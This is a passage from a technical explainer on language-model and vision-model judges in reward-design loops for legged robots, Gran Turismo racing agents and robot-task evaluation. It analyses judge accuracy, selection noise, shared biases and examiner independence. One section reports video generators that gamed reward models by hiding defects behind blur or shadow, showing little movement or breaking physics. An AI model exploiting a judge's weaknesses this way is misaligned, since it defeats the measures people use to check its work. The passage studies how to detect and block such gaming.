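Removing the history lowered accuracy far more than removing the video afterward did. But the second drop, from 10.7% to 1.9%, shows only what video adds to a system with no history, which was already failing on most tasks. The developers did not test history without video, so the experiment doesn't show how much video adds to full ROOT. Claude might do almost as well without video if it had a full record of rewards and measurements. Or the record may be useful only because it contains descriptions of what each robot did. Gao and colleagues' results show that a tree can work without video, but only on tasks with a fitness score.

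Removing the history also removed most of what the three roles had to discuss, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of the tree from the value of the debate. A single model with access to the same tree might choose just as well.

As in the drone study, all evaluation runs for a task use one selected policy, so they don't show how much the results would vary across repeats of the whole ROOT search. The gap between 51.2% and 10.7% is large, but with only three tasks, a lucky or unlucky search could have affected it substantially.

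### When the VLM panel and the measurements disagree

ROOT's own results on trotting are the strongest evidence against its VLM judges. One comparison method, *LAPP* (2025), has a language model compare logs of states and actions, and trains a separate model on those preferences to guide the agent. The other, Language-to-Rewards, turns an instruction into a reward.

| Method | VLM rating of its trot (out of 5) | Measured accuracy |
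|---|---|---|
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |
| Language-to-Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% |

*ROOT* concludes that VLM ratings alone can't establish that a robot's legs are moving in the right pattern. That is probably right, but these figures don't prove it, because the accuracy measures more than the pattern. For the trot and the pace it is a product of four scores:

accuracy = 100 · S · V · C · M

S stands for survival, V for how well the robot tracks a commanded speed of 0.5 m/s, C for the coordination of its foot contacts, and M for smoothness. A low score on any one of them lowers the product, as the example of three invented robots shows.

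| Robot | S | V | C | M | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trots well at the wrong speed | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.9% |
| Has the right speed but the wrong gait | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 9.9% |
| Is slightly off on everything | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 65.6% |

A high rating from the VLMs would be correct for the first robot, since they were judging posture and coordination, but badly wrong for the second. An accuracy of 9.8% is consistent with either case. Speed could plausibly explain LAPP's result, because ROOT removed the hand-written part of LAPP's reward and trained it on the learned preferences alone. Reporting C separately would show whether the VLMs had misjudged the gait.

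Each rating is the average of the scores for posture and coordination, which limits how low the coordination score could have been. Even if every judge gave Language-to-Rewards a perfect 5 for posture, its average for coordination must have been at least 4.22. A score of 4 means that the movement mostly resembles the requested gait, so the panel did think that this robot was trotting. LAPP's coordination score could have been as low as 2.88, and a 3 means rhythmic movement without a clear match to the gait. In that case, the judges may have noticed that something was wrong and liked the posture anyway.

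Human ratings could help settle the question, but people compared only the two ant tasks and the canter.

The accuracy measure can also fail to match the instruction. In the crab-crawl task, the instruction is for the ant to move sideways with coordinated legs and a low, stable body. The measure requires legs on the same side to move together, which isn't in the instruction, and doesn't include body height. On both ant tasks, people preferred ROOT's videos to those of the other methods overall, although the leading methods had higher measured accuracy.

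## A person comments while a model chooses: the Gran Turismo study

RDA and ROOT leave both selection and diagnosis to models. In November 2025, researchers at Sony AI presented a system that divides the work differently. A VLM selects the best of several trained agents, and a person then comments on that agent alone. The agents race cars in Gran Turismo 7, a video game with a realistic driving simulation. Ma and colleagues told the language model to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They kept this vague on purpose, so as not to hint at what a good reward would contain. (Michel Ma led this study. The Ma of Eureka is a different person.)

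The game suits such an experiment because it offers a strong benchmark. Sony's agent, GT Sophy, races at a superhuman level and was trained with a reward that reinforcement learning experts and game designers refined over time. That reward has eight components, including one meant to identify who was at fault in a collision.

### How one round works

1. GPT-4o describes a set of reward components in words and then writes them as code, with a weight for each. It does this ten times independently. It never sees the game's source code, only a commented list of the available variables.
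2. The system runs each function on random states and returns any error to GPT-4o until the code works.
3. It screens the ten rewards and keeps five.
4. It trains a car on each of the five for 300 epochs, about a fifth of the training that GT Sophy receives.
5. GPT-4.1, acting as the VLM, compares the five cars in all ten possible pairs, and a ranking of the results picks the winner.
6. A person watches the winning car and writes a comment.
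7. GPT-4o receives the comment, the winner's code, its component statistics and the instructions from earlier rounds. It can change a weight, rewrite a component, remove one or add one.

Ma and colleagues also tell GPT-4o to limit the number of changes, because making several large changes at once can have unexpected results. This may help prevent the unrequested edits that damaged rewards in the experiments with Eureka's humanoid and the jumping ant.

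Over the four rounds of a run, GPT-4o writes 40 rewards and the system trains 20 cars. In the published algorithm, the person comments at the end of each round, so the fourth comment comes after the last rewards are written and only the first three can affect the result. The researchers then train new cars from scratch for 1,500 epochs, using the reward that won the last round.

A four-lap race lasts 10 to 30 minutes, so for the comparison in step 5, GPT-4.1 sees only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever ends sooner, at ten frames per second and in 15-second clips. For each clip, GPT-4.1 receives the frames and logged data for both cars, describes what each car does and compares them. A language model then reads all the descriptions and names the better car, with no option to call a tie. Ma and colleagues found it important to show both cars together, because an inaccurate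 description does little harm if it still gets the difference between the cars right.

Three minutes of driving make 12 clips, so a round can require 120 clip comparisons. This examines the driving much more closely than a sample of 20 frames can. But a car that drives cleanly on the first lap and rams a rival on the third looks faultless to this judge. The judge also evaluates cars before they finish training, which may favour rewards that produce quick early progress over rewards that would produce a better car after 1,500 epochs.

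### Ranking five cars from ten verdicts

Ma and colleagues turn the ten verdicts into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each car i a positive strength π_i and sets the probability that car i beats car j to

p(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A car of strength 3 should beat a car of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely, which are those that maximise the product of the verdicts' probabilities.

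REvolve's Elo ratings use the same Bradley–Terry formula, with π = 10^(R/400). Elo adjusts two ratings after each comparison, so the order of the comparisons affects the result, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the verdicts at once.

With only five cars, the Bradley-Terry model does little more than count wins. Butler and Whelan (2000) explain in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that when all competitors meet equally often, the model ranks them by their win–loss records. Each car meets the other four once, as in this invented round.

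| Car | Beats | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 |
| C | D, E | 2 |
| D | E | 1 |
| E | A | 1 |

A and B get the same strength because both have three wins, even though A beat B directly, so the system would need another rule to choose between them. If a car wins all four comparisons, its strength has no finite estimate, because a higher value always fits the verdicts better. That car still ranks first, so the selection works. The model is more useful for uneven schedules, where competitors face different numbers of opponents of different strength. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) describes this use as the natural extension of counting wins.

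The ranking covers only the cars from the current round. If all five are worse than the previous winner, the published algorithm still builds the next round on one of them. The person may point out the decline in their next comment, but the selection step would not detect it.

### Screening rewards before training

Training a car takes far longer than writing a reward, so the system tries to discard bad rewards before it trains anything. It stores every verdict from earlier rounds, along with the logged driving of both cars. For each new reward, it calculates the average reward per time step that each stored car would have earned, and checks whether the car that the VLM preferred earns more. If the reward agrees with P of D stored preferences, its trajectory alignment coefficient is

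σ = (2P − D) / D

The coefficient is 1 if the reward matches every preference, 0 if it matches half and −1 if it matches none. A reward that matches eight of ten preferences has a coefficient of (16 − 10)/10 = 0.6. The system keeps the five rewards with the highest coefficients.

Suppose car X averaged 50 m/s but spent 10% of its time touching other cars, car Y averaged 48 m/s without touching any, and the VLM preferred Y. In the two candidate rewards below, contact is 1 while the car touches another and 0 otherwise.

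| New reward | Average for X | Average for Y | Agrees with the VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed − 10·contact | 49 | 48 | No |
| speed − 50·contact | 45 | 48 | Yes |

The check takes almost no compute, since it only applies a formula to old logs, but it tests a reward only on behaviour that some earlier agent has already shown. The revised trotting reward, for instance, would match the ranking of a judge who preferred the trotting robot to the dragging one. It scores bouncing on all four feet even higher, but the coefficient can't show this until some robot has bounced and a judge has rejected the bouncing.

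Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced the coefficient in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, as a way for designers to check a reward against an expert's preferences. Their version allows for ties:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

Q is the number of disagreements, X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward ranks as equal, and Y₀ is the number that only the expert ranks as equal. Without ties, Q is D − P and the formula reduces to the one above.

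Their worked example is a self-driving car whose reward adds up to 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time earns 0.9·10 − 0.1·50 = 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. A person would probably rather leave the car parked. The safe trip and the certain crash bring the total to four options, which form six pairs, and the reward gets only this one pair wrong. The coefficient is therefore (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Since every pair counts equally, the coefficient can be fairly high even when the reward makes a dangerous error.

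In a test of the coefficient, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners had to choose which of two ready-made rewards would better train an agent to look for food and water on a small grid. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions and 93% of the time when they also had the coefficient. With the coefficient, their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. They also finished sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured time excluded the time an expert would need to rank the recordings. The ranking in this study came from the task's own score, so the preferences behind the coefficient contained no human error.

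*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) followed up with a harder task, in which another 11 practitioners set the eight weights in a reward for landing a spacecraft between two flags. The agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when their designers had seen the coefficient and 20% when they had not. Even with the coefficient, designers adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

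### Too few preferences to screen with

Both user studies used preferences from a reliable source. The Gran Turismo system has to collect its own from a VLM and gets only a few. Ma and colleagues pooled all 400 preferences from ten runs, drew samples of different sizes, and checked how well the coefficient computed from each sample predicted which of two rewards would produce the preferred car. The coefficient's predictions were clearly better than chance only with around 100 preferences.

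A run collects ten preferences per round, for a total of 40. The last ten arrive after the final screening, so the four screenings used 0, 10, 20 and 30 preferences. Ma and colleagues conclude that the screening probably contributed little to their results, so training five of the ten rewards chosen at random might have worked about as well.

Even 100 may be optimistic. The researchers tested each sample against the full set it came from, so they tested the coefficient partly on verdicts they had already used to calculate it. In a real run, the stored preferences can't include a car trained on the new reward, because nobody has trained one yet.

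More cars per round would supply preferences faster, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of cars. Fifteen cars make 105 pairs but require three times as much training. Ma and colleagues also suggest collecting an initial set of preferences before the search begins.

In a follow-up study with more data from the same game, Muslimani and colleagues used a smooth version of the coefficient to adjust weights in a reward written by people. From 118 preferences for timid driving, the method set the reward for overtaking to zero and raised the collision penalty from 0.5 to 2.4. The resulting cars had fewer collisions and finished further back than cars trained on the default reward. This is an easier problem than screening whole reward functions, since people had already written the right components and the method had only two weights to learn.

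### Ten runs against GT Sophy

Ma and colleagues ran the full system and two reduced versions ten times each and compared the results. One reduced version writes and trains a single reward per round and still receives human comments, which makes it essentially Text2Reward. The other still searches over ten rewards, but a language model writes the comments instead of a person.

Each final car started last in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. The researchers measured sportsmanship by how long the car spent touching other cars and how long it spent off the track. They trained five GT Sophy agents and used the worst result on each measure as the limit. An agent was valid if it stayed within both limits. Otherwise, they counted it as finishing last.

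| | Full system | Human comments, one reward per round | Model comments, ten rewards per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars trained per run during the search | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| Valid agents | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Agents better than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best car's average distance to the leader | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

For comparison, GT Sophy's average distance to the leader was 318 metres, and a human expert with over 25 years of experience in the series averaged 549 metres.

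All three versions could therefore produce a car that beat GT Sophy, but only the full system stayed within the limits every time. Ma and colleagues also gave the system two tasks that nobody had tried with reinforcement learning in this game, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. People who watched the cars judged that one run was enough for each task, but the researchers can't say how close these cars come to the best possible driving.

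### Comments against search

Replacing the human comments with a model's reduced the number of valid agents from ten to three, while removing the search reduced it from ten to eight. If human and model comments worked equally well, a gap as wide as 10 to 3 would arise about 0.3% of the time, so the human comments made a clear difference to validity. If the search had no effect, a gap as wide as 10 to 8 would arise almost half the time, and a gap as wide as 3 to 1 in agents better than GT Sophy would arise more than half the time. Searching over more rewards may plausibly have helped too, but ten runs are too few to establish this.

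The result is weaker evidence about models as critics than it seems, because Ma and colleagues told the model to summarize the car's behaviour objectively, without saying whether anything was good or bad. A person could write that the car was too aggressive in corners, but the model could only report that the car touched two others in a corner, and GPT-4o then had to decide whether that was a problem. The model also worked from descriptions of the opening minutes, while the person was free to watch the whole race.

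*ROOT* reports good gaits without any human comments, using a newer VLM that must list what still differs from the instruction. It did not test racing, so it doesn't show that a model's comments would now keep a car within the limits. But its result is a reason not to treat 3 of 10 as a measure of how well models can critique.

One of the researchers wrote all the human comments, so the ten runs show how much the outcome varies with the training and the generated code, but not with the commentator. A researcher on the study also knows what reward code can express and what the study counts as success, and so may comment on exactly the contacts and track limits that decide validity, while an ordinary player might write that the car drives rudely.

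The limits capture only part of sportsmanship. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line* explains that in motorsport, referees called stewards watch the race and penalize bad behaviour. Contact time doesn't show who caused a collision, so it counts against a car hit from behind just as it does against one that rams the car ahead. A car that forces others to swerve without touching them adds no contact time. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that human judges usually evaluate production versions of such agents. The ten valid agents touch other cars and leave the track no more than GT Sophy does, which is a good result but covers only part of the instruction.

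Ma and colleagues analysed 200 of the full system's rewards, twenty from each run. All 200 contain terms for progress, collisions and track limits, and 91% penalize jerky driving. By adjusting only the weights, they could make nearly every reward correlate almost perfectly with the best one. The rewards therefore differ mainly in how much each component counts, which suggests that the comments may have changed the weights. For example, GPT-4o can use a remark that the car hits others too often to choose which weight to raise.

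Matching the best reward's weights still does not guarantee an equally good car. The researchers retuned the rewards from two poor runs in this way and trained new cars. One reward improved, while the other produced a car that finished in better positions but collided more.

### How often the VLM agrees with people

The full system depends on GPT-4.1 to choose the car that the person comments on. To check its choices, Ma and colleagues drew ten rounds at random, which gave 100 pairs of cars. Ten people who knew the game judged 20 to 30 pairs each from video, and every pair had at least two judges. GPT-4.1 judged the same pairs from video and logged data together, from the data alone, and from the video alone.

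The last column of the table is an estimate that assumes every pair has a right answer, all pairs are equally hard, and judges make mistakes independently. If each person is right with probability q, two people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 78.5% agreement implies that q is about 0.88.

| Judge | Agreement with a person | Estimated share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 78.5% | 88% |
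| VLM with video and data | 74.1% | 82% |
| VLM with data only | 71.5% | 78% |
| VLM with video only | 63.0% | 67% |

Random choices would agree with a person half the time. With both kinds of input, GPT-4.1 agrees with a person almost as often as a second person does, which supports using it for selection in this game. A better VLM could exceed the 78.5% agreement between two people, which Ma and colleagues suggest treating as an upper bound. That figure includes both people's mistakes. On the assumptions above, a judge that was always right would agree with a person 88% of the time.

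Errors in single verdicts can change which car wins. The best of five cars should win all four of its comparisons. By the same estimates, a judge who is right 82% of the time gives it at least three wins in about 85% of rounds. For a judge who is right 67% of the time, this falls to about 60%, and another car will often finish ahead.

### Judges that see only video

The people in this study saw only video, so the video contained what they needed. GPT-4.1 got much less from it. Adding video to the data raised its agreement by less than three points, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs. Removing the data lowered its agreement by 11 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

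*BrowserArena* (2025), which compares AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, reports that GPT-4o as a judge agreed with people less often when it saw screen recordings. It agreed with them 79% of the time when it read only a text log of each agent's actions, 68% when it had both the log and the recordings, and 48% when it had only the recordings. The test used only 25 tasks and allowed ties, so these figures are rough and not directly comparable with those from Gran Turismo.

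Because the data matter so much, the racing result is also weaker evidence that a VLM can replace a fitness score. Ma and colleagues evaluate their final cars by finishing position, contact time and time off the track, all taken from the simulator. A designer could have combined these measures into a rough score and used it to select cars without a VLM. For an instruction such as "creep forward like a spider", the logs contain no comparable measure of success. The VLM judge must then rely much more on visual input, so the 63% figure is a better guide than the 74% figure.

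That figure is for a model from 2025, and newer tests of judges that see only video report higher figures. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 looked at 32 frames from each of 100 clips of real robots and judged whether the robot had succeeded. It matched the human label on 78 clips. Most of its mistakes were missed successes. It rejected about a third of the successful attempts but accepted only one in ten of the failed ones.

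*R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same procedure as the Gran Turismo study. A VLM describes each robot video and compares the descriptions, and a Bradley–Terry model ranks the policies. Averaged over eight open models, the VLMs agreed with the majority of three people on 83% of pairs in one set of simulated tasks and 92% in another. Swapping the order of the videos left the verdict unchanged in 91.5% of cases, though the VLMs tended slightly to favour the first video when the two were nearly tied.

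These judges had an easier job in two respects. A majority of three people makes fewer mistakes than one person, so a good judge will agree with it more often. The policies also differed more in skill. In the set with 92% agreement, their success rates on the real robot ranged from about 2% to 66%, so many of the pairs must have been easy to tell apart. In a Gran Turismo round, by contrast, the judge has to find the best of five drivers who were all trained with similar reward components and may differ only in how closely they pass.

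VLMs may still be particularly weak at judging contact. *FailBench* (2026), which tests how well VLMs recognize failed robot tasks, reports that removing irrelevant parts of the picture improves their judgments but does not enable them to infer physical state. The visible difference between a gripper holding an object and not holding it, or between two cars touching and only coming close, can be a few pixels. A simulator can usually report contact directly, so a designer who has that signal should give it to the VLM along with the video.

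## How a judge's mistakes enter the reward code

GPT-4.1 disagreed with a person on about a quarter of the pairs of racing cars, but the search still found good rewards. The same error rate could do more damage elsewhere, depending on what kind of mistakes the judge makes and whether the loop uses its verdicts to select a candidate or to decide what to change in the code.

### Four kinds of mistake

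A judge can miss a fault, report a fault that isn't there, blame the wrong cause for a real fault, or hold the behaviour to the wrong standard. The table gives an example of each for the robot that should trot.

| Mistake | Example | Effect on selection | Effect on diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a fault | The hind legs drag, but the judge reports a clean trot | The dragging robot's code can win | Nobody asks for a term for the feet |
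| Reporting an absent fault | The robot trots, but blurred frames make a hind foot seem to drag | The trotting robot's code can lose | The language model rewards lifting the hind feet, and the robot learns to prance |
| Naming the wrong cause | The hind legs drag, and the judge blames low speed | None, if the judge still ranks the robot low | The language model raises the weight on speed |
| Applying the wrong standard | The robot paces, and the judge believes that this is a trot | The pacing robot's code wins | The language model rewards same-side feet for landing together |

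If the judge selects the wrong candidate, the damage is limited because it can only choose among candidates that already exist, and a later round can return to the losing code if the system stores it. A wrong diagnosis can be more harmful because it adds a new incentive to the reward, and training then favours whatever behaviour gets the most reward from that incentive.

Suppose the judge blames the dragging on low speed, and the language model responds by doubling the weight on speed. The current reward is speed − 0.5·|height − 0.3| + 0.5·c, where c is again the share of steps on which diagonally opposite feet land together. Before the edit, a robot that drags its hind legs at 1.4 m/s earns 1.50 and one that trots at 1.0 m/s earns 1.45. After the edit, they earn 2.90 and 2.45, so the advantage of dragging grows from 0.05 to 0.45.

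*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for checking robot behaviour, makes a related distinction. A score's errors tend to average out when it only ranks candidates produced without it, but training a policy on the score pushes the policy toward cases where the score is wrong, and one rare case can make the score useless.

A loop that revises reward code falls somewhere between these. The policy never trains on the judge's verdict, but in each round the loop keeps the code the judge rates highest and edits it to raise that rating. This also searches for the judge's weaknesses, but slowly, over a few dozen candidates instead of millions of training steps.

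### A judge that takes a pace for a trot

Let p be the share of steps on which same-side feet land together, as they do in a pace. Suppose one round produced the two candidates below, both moving at 1.0 m/s at the right height. The language model wrote the second reward because it confused the two gaits.

| Candidate | Term for foot timing | c | p | Reward under its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
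| Trotting robot | 0.5·c | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| Pacing robot | 0.5·p | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.45 |

A judge might choose the pacing robot because the video frames are too far apart to show which feet move together. Both robots then seem to step regularly, so the judge picks the one that looks smoother, which could be the trotting robot in another pair of videos. But a judge with the wrong definition of a trot will see the leg movements correctly and still pick the pacing robot every time.

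The judge's advice will be wrong too. The judge might praise the trot and recommend that the legs on each side move together more consistently, and the language model might respond by raising the weight on p from 0.5 to 1.0. This change would raise the pacing robot's reward from 1.45 to 1.90, but a trotting robot's reward only from about 1.03 to 1.05.

Nothing in the log then looks wrong. The robot paces more regularly, so p rises and the judge rates it higher. If the language model named the component trot_reward, its statistics will show the trot reward going up. Someone who knows what a trot is could find the error by reading the formula, and anyone could find it by measuring c.

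### Selection with a noisy judge

A simple model illustrates how random error affects selection, though it doesn't describe any particular judge. Suppose the true quality of n candidates follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σu. The judge's score for each candidate is its true quality plus an independent normal error with standard deviation σe, and the loop keeps the candidate with the highest score.

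The scores have a standard deviation of √(σu² + σe²). Let m be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.16 for n = 5 and 1.77 for n = 16. On average, the winning score exceeds the mean by

m·√(σu² + σe²)

Part of this lead is real and part is luck. With normal distributions, the lead divides on average in proportion to the two variances, so true quality accounts for a fraction σu²/(σu² + σe²) of it and the judge's error for the rest. Multiplying the lead by each fraction gives

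expected gain = m·σu² / √(σu² + σe²)

expected overrating = m·σe² / √(σu² + σe²)

The gain is how much better the chosen candidate is than an average one, and the overrating is how far its score exceeds its true quality. The table sets σu to 1.

| Candidates | Judge's error σe | Expected gain | Expected overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.16 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.52 | 2.08 |
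| 16 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

With an error of 1, a judge choosing among 16 candidates does slightly better than a perfect judge choosing among five, so generating more candidates can make up for a noisy judge. But the judge also overrates the winner more as the number of candidates grows, because each one is another chance for a lucky score. When σu and σe are equal, the winner's lead over the average looks twice as large as it is. A designer who wants to know how good the winner is should therefore judge it again on new recordings.

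The model also assumes that the candidates are independent. If many are near copies, as Eureka's can be, 16 candidates may offer no more choice than a few.

### Why repeated judging doesn't remove a bias

Averaging k independent verdicts on each candidate divides the variance of the judge's error by k. With 16 candidates and σu = σe = 1, four verdicts per candidate raise the expected gain from 1.25 to 1.58 and cut the overrating from 1.25 to 0.39.

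However, part of the error may recur in every verdict on the same candidate, for instance because the judge always overrates a certain pace. Averaging the verdicts doesn't reduce this part. The table compares a judge whose error is entirely random with one whose recurring error accounts for half of the error variance.

| Verdicts per candidate | Gain, all random | Overrating, all random | Gain, half recurring | Overrating, half recurring |
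|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 0.39 | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 1.71 | 0.11 | 1.43 | 0.76 |
| Unlimited | 1.77 | 0 | 1.44 | 0.72 |

Majority votes can make a bias worse. If a model mistakes a pacing robot for a trotting one in 60% of its verdicts, the majority of five verdicts is wrong 68% of the time and the majority of 15 is wrong 79% of the time. Voting does reduce the error if the model makes this mistake in only 30% of its verdicts, to about 16% with five verdicts and about 5% with 15.

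A bias that raises every candidate's score by the same amount does not change which one is selected. But if the loop stops once a candidate reaches a fixed score, the bias will end the search too early.

### How often VLM judges are wrong

*FailBench* tested 13 models on recordings of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. The models had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognizes, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. The models did well when they only had to see which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success depends on contact between small parts, none scored above 0.60.

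When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to call the attempt a success. In one recording, an apple drops from the gripper and never reaches the bowl. Gemma 4, the strongest open model in the test, wrote that it could clearly see the apple in the bowl. In another, the grapes appear to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other cameras show them still on the table. Gemma 4 again answered that the robot had succeeded. Its reasoning was longer on average when it was wrong (1,868 characters) than when it was right (1,464), so a lack of reasoning doesn't explain the mistakes.

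*RoboReward* had 22 models score 2,831 recordings from 1 to 5 and compared the results with human-verified scores. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 points on average, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85. Errors also differed widely between the benchmark's data sets, and Gemini 3 Pro was off by 0.40 on one and 1.49 on another. Many of the failures in the test are successful recordings paired with an instruction that the robot wasn't following, so the test measures attention to the instruction at least as much as the ability to notice a slip.

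In the same study, more accurate judges produced better policies in three simulated tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. On a real robot arm, the researchers used three sources of reward and ran 20 trials for each task.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

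These policies trained directly on the judges' verdicts, so the figures don't apply to loops that write reward code, although the ranking of the judges might.

RoboReward 8B, a model fine-tuned for judging, came first on its developers' own benchmark, with an average error of 0.67 compared with 0.89 for the model it was fine-tuned from. In *FailBench*, however, it scored 0.62, below its starting model's 0.68, and the other four specialized judges also did worse than their starting models. Two of these answered "failure" to almost everything, and one of the two had an earlier reported accuracy of 81% on a test in which 80% of the attempts were failures.

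*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% for a judge trained on 52,598 records. The 268 test episodes all came from one model of robot arm, the SO-101. On the SO-101 recordings in *FailBench*, which are probably harder or at least different, the best of the 13 models reached 0.78. The newer *RoboJev* judge may well be better, but only a test on recordings from other sources would show by how much.

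For reward code, these benchmarks have two limitations. Every recording in *FailBench* shows a robot arm with a simple gripper at a table, so its results are weak evidence of whether a VLM can tell a trot from a pace. It also tests only whether the VLM can judge if the robot succeeded. This measures missed and imagined faults, but a judge could get every verdict right and still name the wrong cause, and diagnosis depends most on getting the cause right. The strongest model tested dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

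### Deliberately deceptive videos

Testing a judge on ordinary recordings doesn't show how well it scores outputs once a search has begun to exploit its weaknesses. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, using models that generate videos of robots at work. They trained the generators on scores from two existing reward models and found that some videos got high scores by hiding defects behind blur or shadow, showing little movement, simplifying the background or breaking physical laws.

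They then tested judges on 80 such clips and controls. The robot failed in 57, the outcome wasn't visible in three, and the robot made real progress in 20. The table counts two kinds of error: rewarding a clip where the robot failed or the outcome wasn't visible, and giving no reward to a clip where the robot made real progress.

| Judge | Doubao 2.1 Pro: undeserved rewards (of 60) | Doubao 2.1 Pro: progress ignored (of 20) | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next: undeserved rewards (of 60) | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next: progress ignored (of 20) |
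|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked for a score directly | 50 | 1 | 57 | 0 |
| Full system without its failure gate | 48 | 3 | 51 | 1 |
| Full system | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In the full system, the model first describes the video without access to the instruction, so that the instruction doesn't bias the description. It then lists what the instruction requires, re-examines doubtful frames and checks its assessment against the list. A failure gate sets the reward to zero if the evidence shows that the task failed, or if an essential part of the task isn't visible.

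Almost all of the improvement came from the gate. The formula underneath it shows why:

reward = (0.7·T + 0.2·P + 0.1·V)·(0.5 + 0.5·P)

T scores the task, P physical plausibility and V picture quality. Without the gate, a clip in which the robot fails (T = 0) but moves plausibly in a clear picture (P = V = 1) earns 0.3. Many of the undeserved rewards in the ungated version may therefore have come from the formula giving failed clips credit for plausibility and picture quality, rather than from the judge missing a fault. Giving a failure 0.3 does no harm in selection as long as successes score higher, but the counts don't show whether they did.

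The zeros in the last row are also optimistic estimates. Li and colleagues revised their system through 16 versions using the same videos, and the reference labels came from an automatic process instead of people. New clips could reveal mistakes that these videos didn't.

### Why the critic should not be the examiner

Li and colleagues also had Doubao judge whether each reward was reasonable, on these 80 clips and 100 ordinary ones. It accepted 178 of the 180 rewards from the system built on Doubao and 159 of the 180 from the one built on Qwen. The two systems had differed by only four errors when checked against the automatic labels for the 80 clips. The larger gap in Doubao's judgments may have arisen because the Doubao system did better on the ordinary clips, because Doubao accepted its own reasoning more readily, or both. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a judge from the same model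 family may inflate the result. They hid which method had produced each reward, but this doesn't prevent the judge and the critic from misreading a video in the same way.

The selection formula gives a rough size for the problem. Suppose there are again 16 candidates with σu = σe = 1, and half of the variance in the critic's error comes from biases shared by its whole model family. The winner is truly 1.25 better than average, and an unrelated examiner with no bias of its own would, on average, report that figure in the final evaluation. An examiner from the critic's family would be free of the critic's random error but would share its bias, for example by also mistaking a pacing gait for a trot. It would report about 1.87 on average, which is 50% too high.

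RDA's evaluation may have this weakness, since GPT-4.1 examined work that GPT-5 had guided. How serious it is depends on how often models from one family make the same mistakes. *FailBench* measures this overlap by dividing the number of attempts that both models misjudged by the number that at least one misjudged. The overlap was 0.40 between the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL, and 0.30 between the 8B version and Gemini 3 Flash. But Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4, both from Google, overlapped by only 0.27, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o (0.26). The highest overlap, 0.82, was between the two specialized judges that nearly always answered "failure". Choosing an examiner from another family is a sensible precaution, but a designer with some labelled recordings can measure the overlap directly.

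Wan and colleagues propose a check that would work for these loops. Score the first and last versions of a policy twice, once with the judge that guided the search and once with a panel of judges that played no part in it, and compute

confirmed share = (gain according to the panel) / (gain according to the guiding judge)

If the guiding judge's score rises by 2 points and the panel's rises by 0.5 on the same scale, only a quarter of the gain appears in the panel's score. This check would take little work here because it needs only two candidates per run. Wan and colleagues report no such measurement for a learned judge in robotics.

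### Judges written as code

A judge can also be a program that computes its verdict from simulator variables. Krafton AI's *Prompt-to-Policy* (2026) has a language model write such a judge alongside the reward. After training, the code judge and a VLM both evaluate the policy, and a synthesizer combines their verdicts. The run ends if the policy passes. Otherwise, another language model diagnoses the failure, rewrites the reward and adjusts the training settings.

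The two judges should make different mistakes. A code judge that computes c would reject the pacing robot however convincing it looked on video. It would give a full score to the robot that bounces on all four feet, which the VLM might reject. Suppose the code judge passes 10% of bad policies and the VLM passes 20%. If their mistakes are independent and both must approve, 2% of bad policies get through. Requiring both approvals also rejects more good policies. If each judge rejects 10% of good policies, together they reject 19%.

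The mistakes won't be independent if they come from a language model's misinterpretation of the instruction. If the model incorrectly defines a trot as a gait in which same-side feet land together, it will write this into both the reward and the judge, and the two programs will agree. Krafton AI's README doesn't report how often either judge is right or whether the pair does better than one alone, so for now the case for combining the judges rests on reasoning rather than a test.

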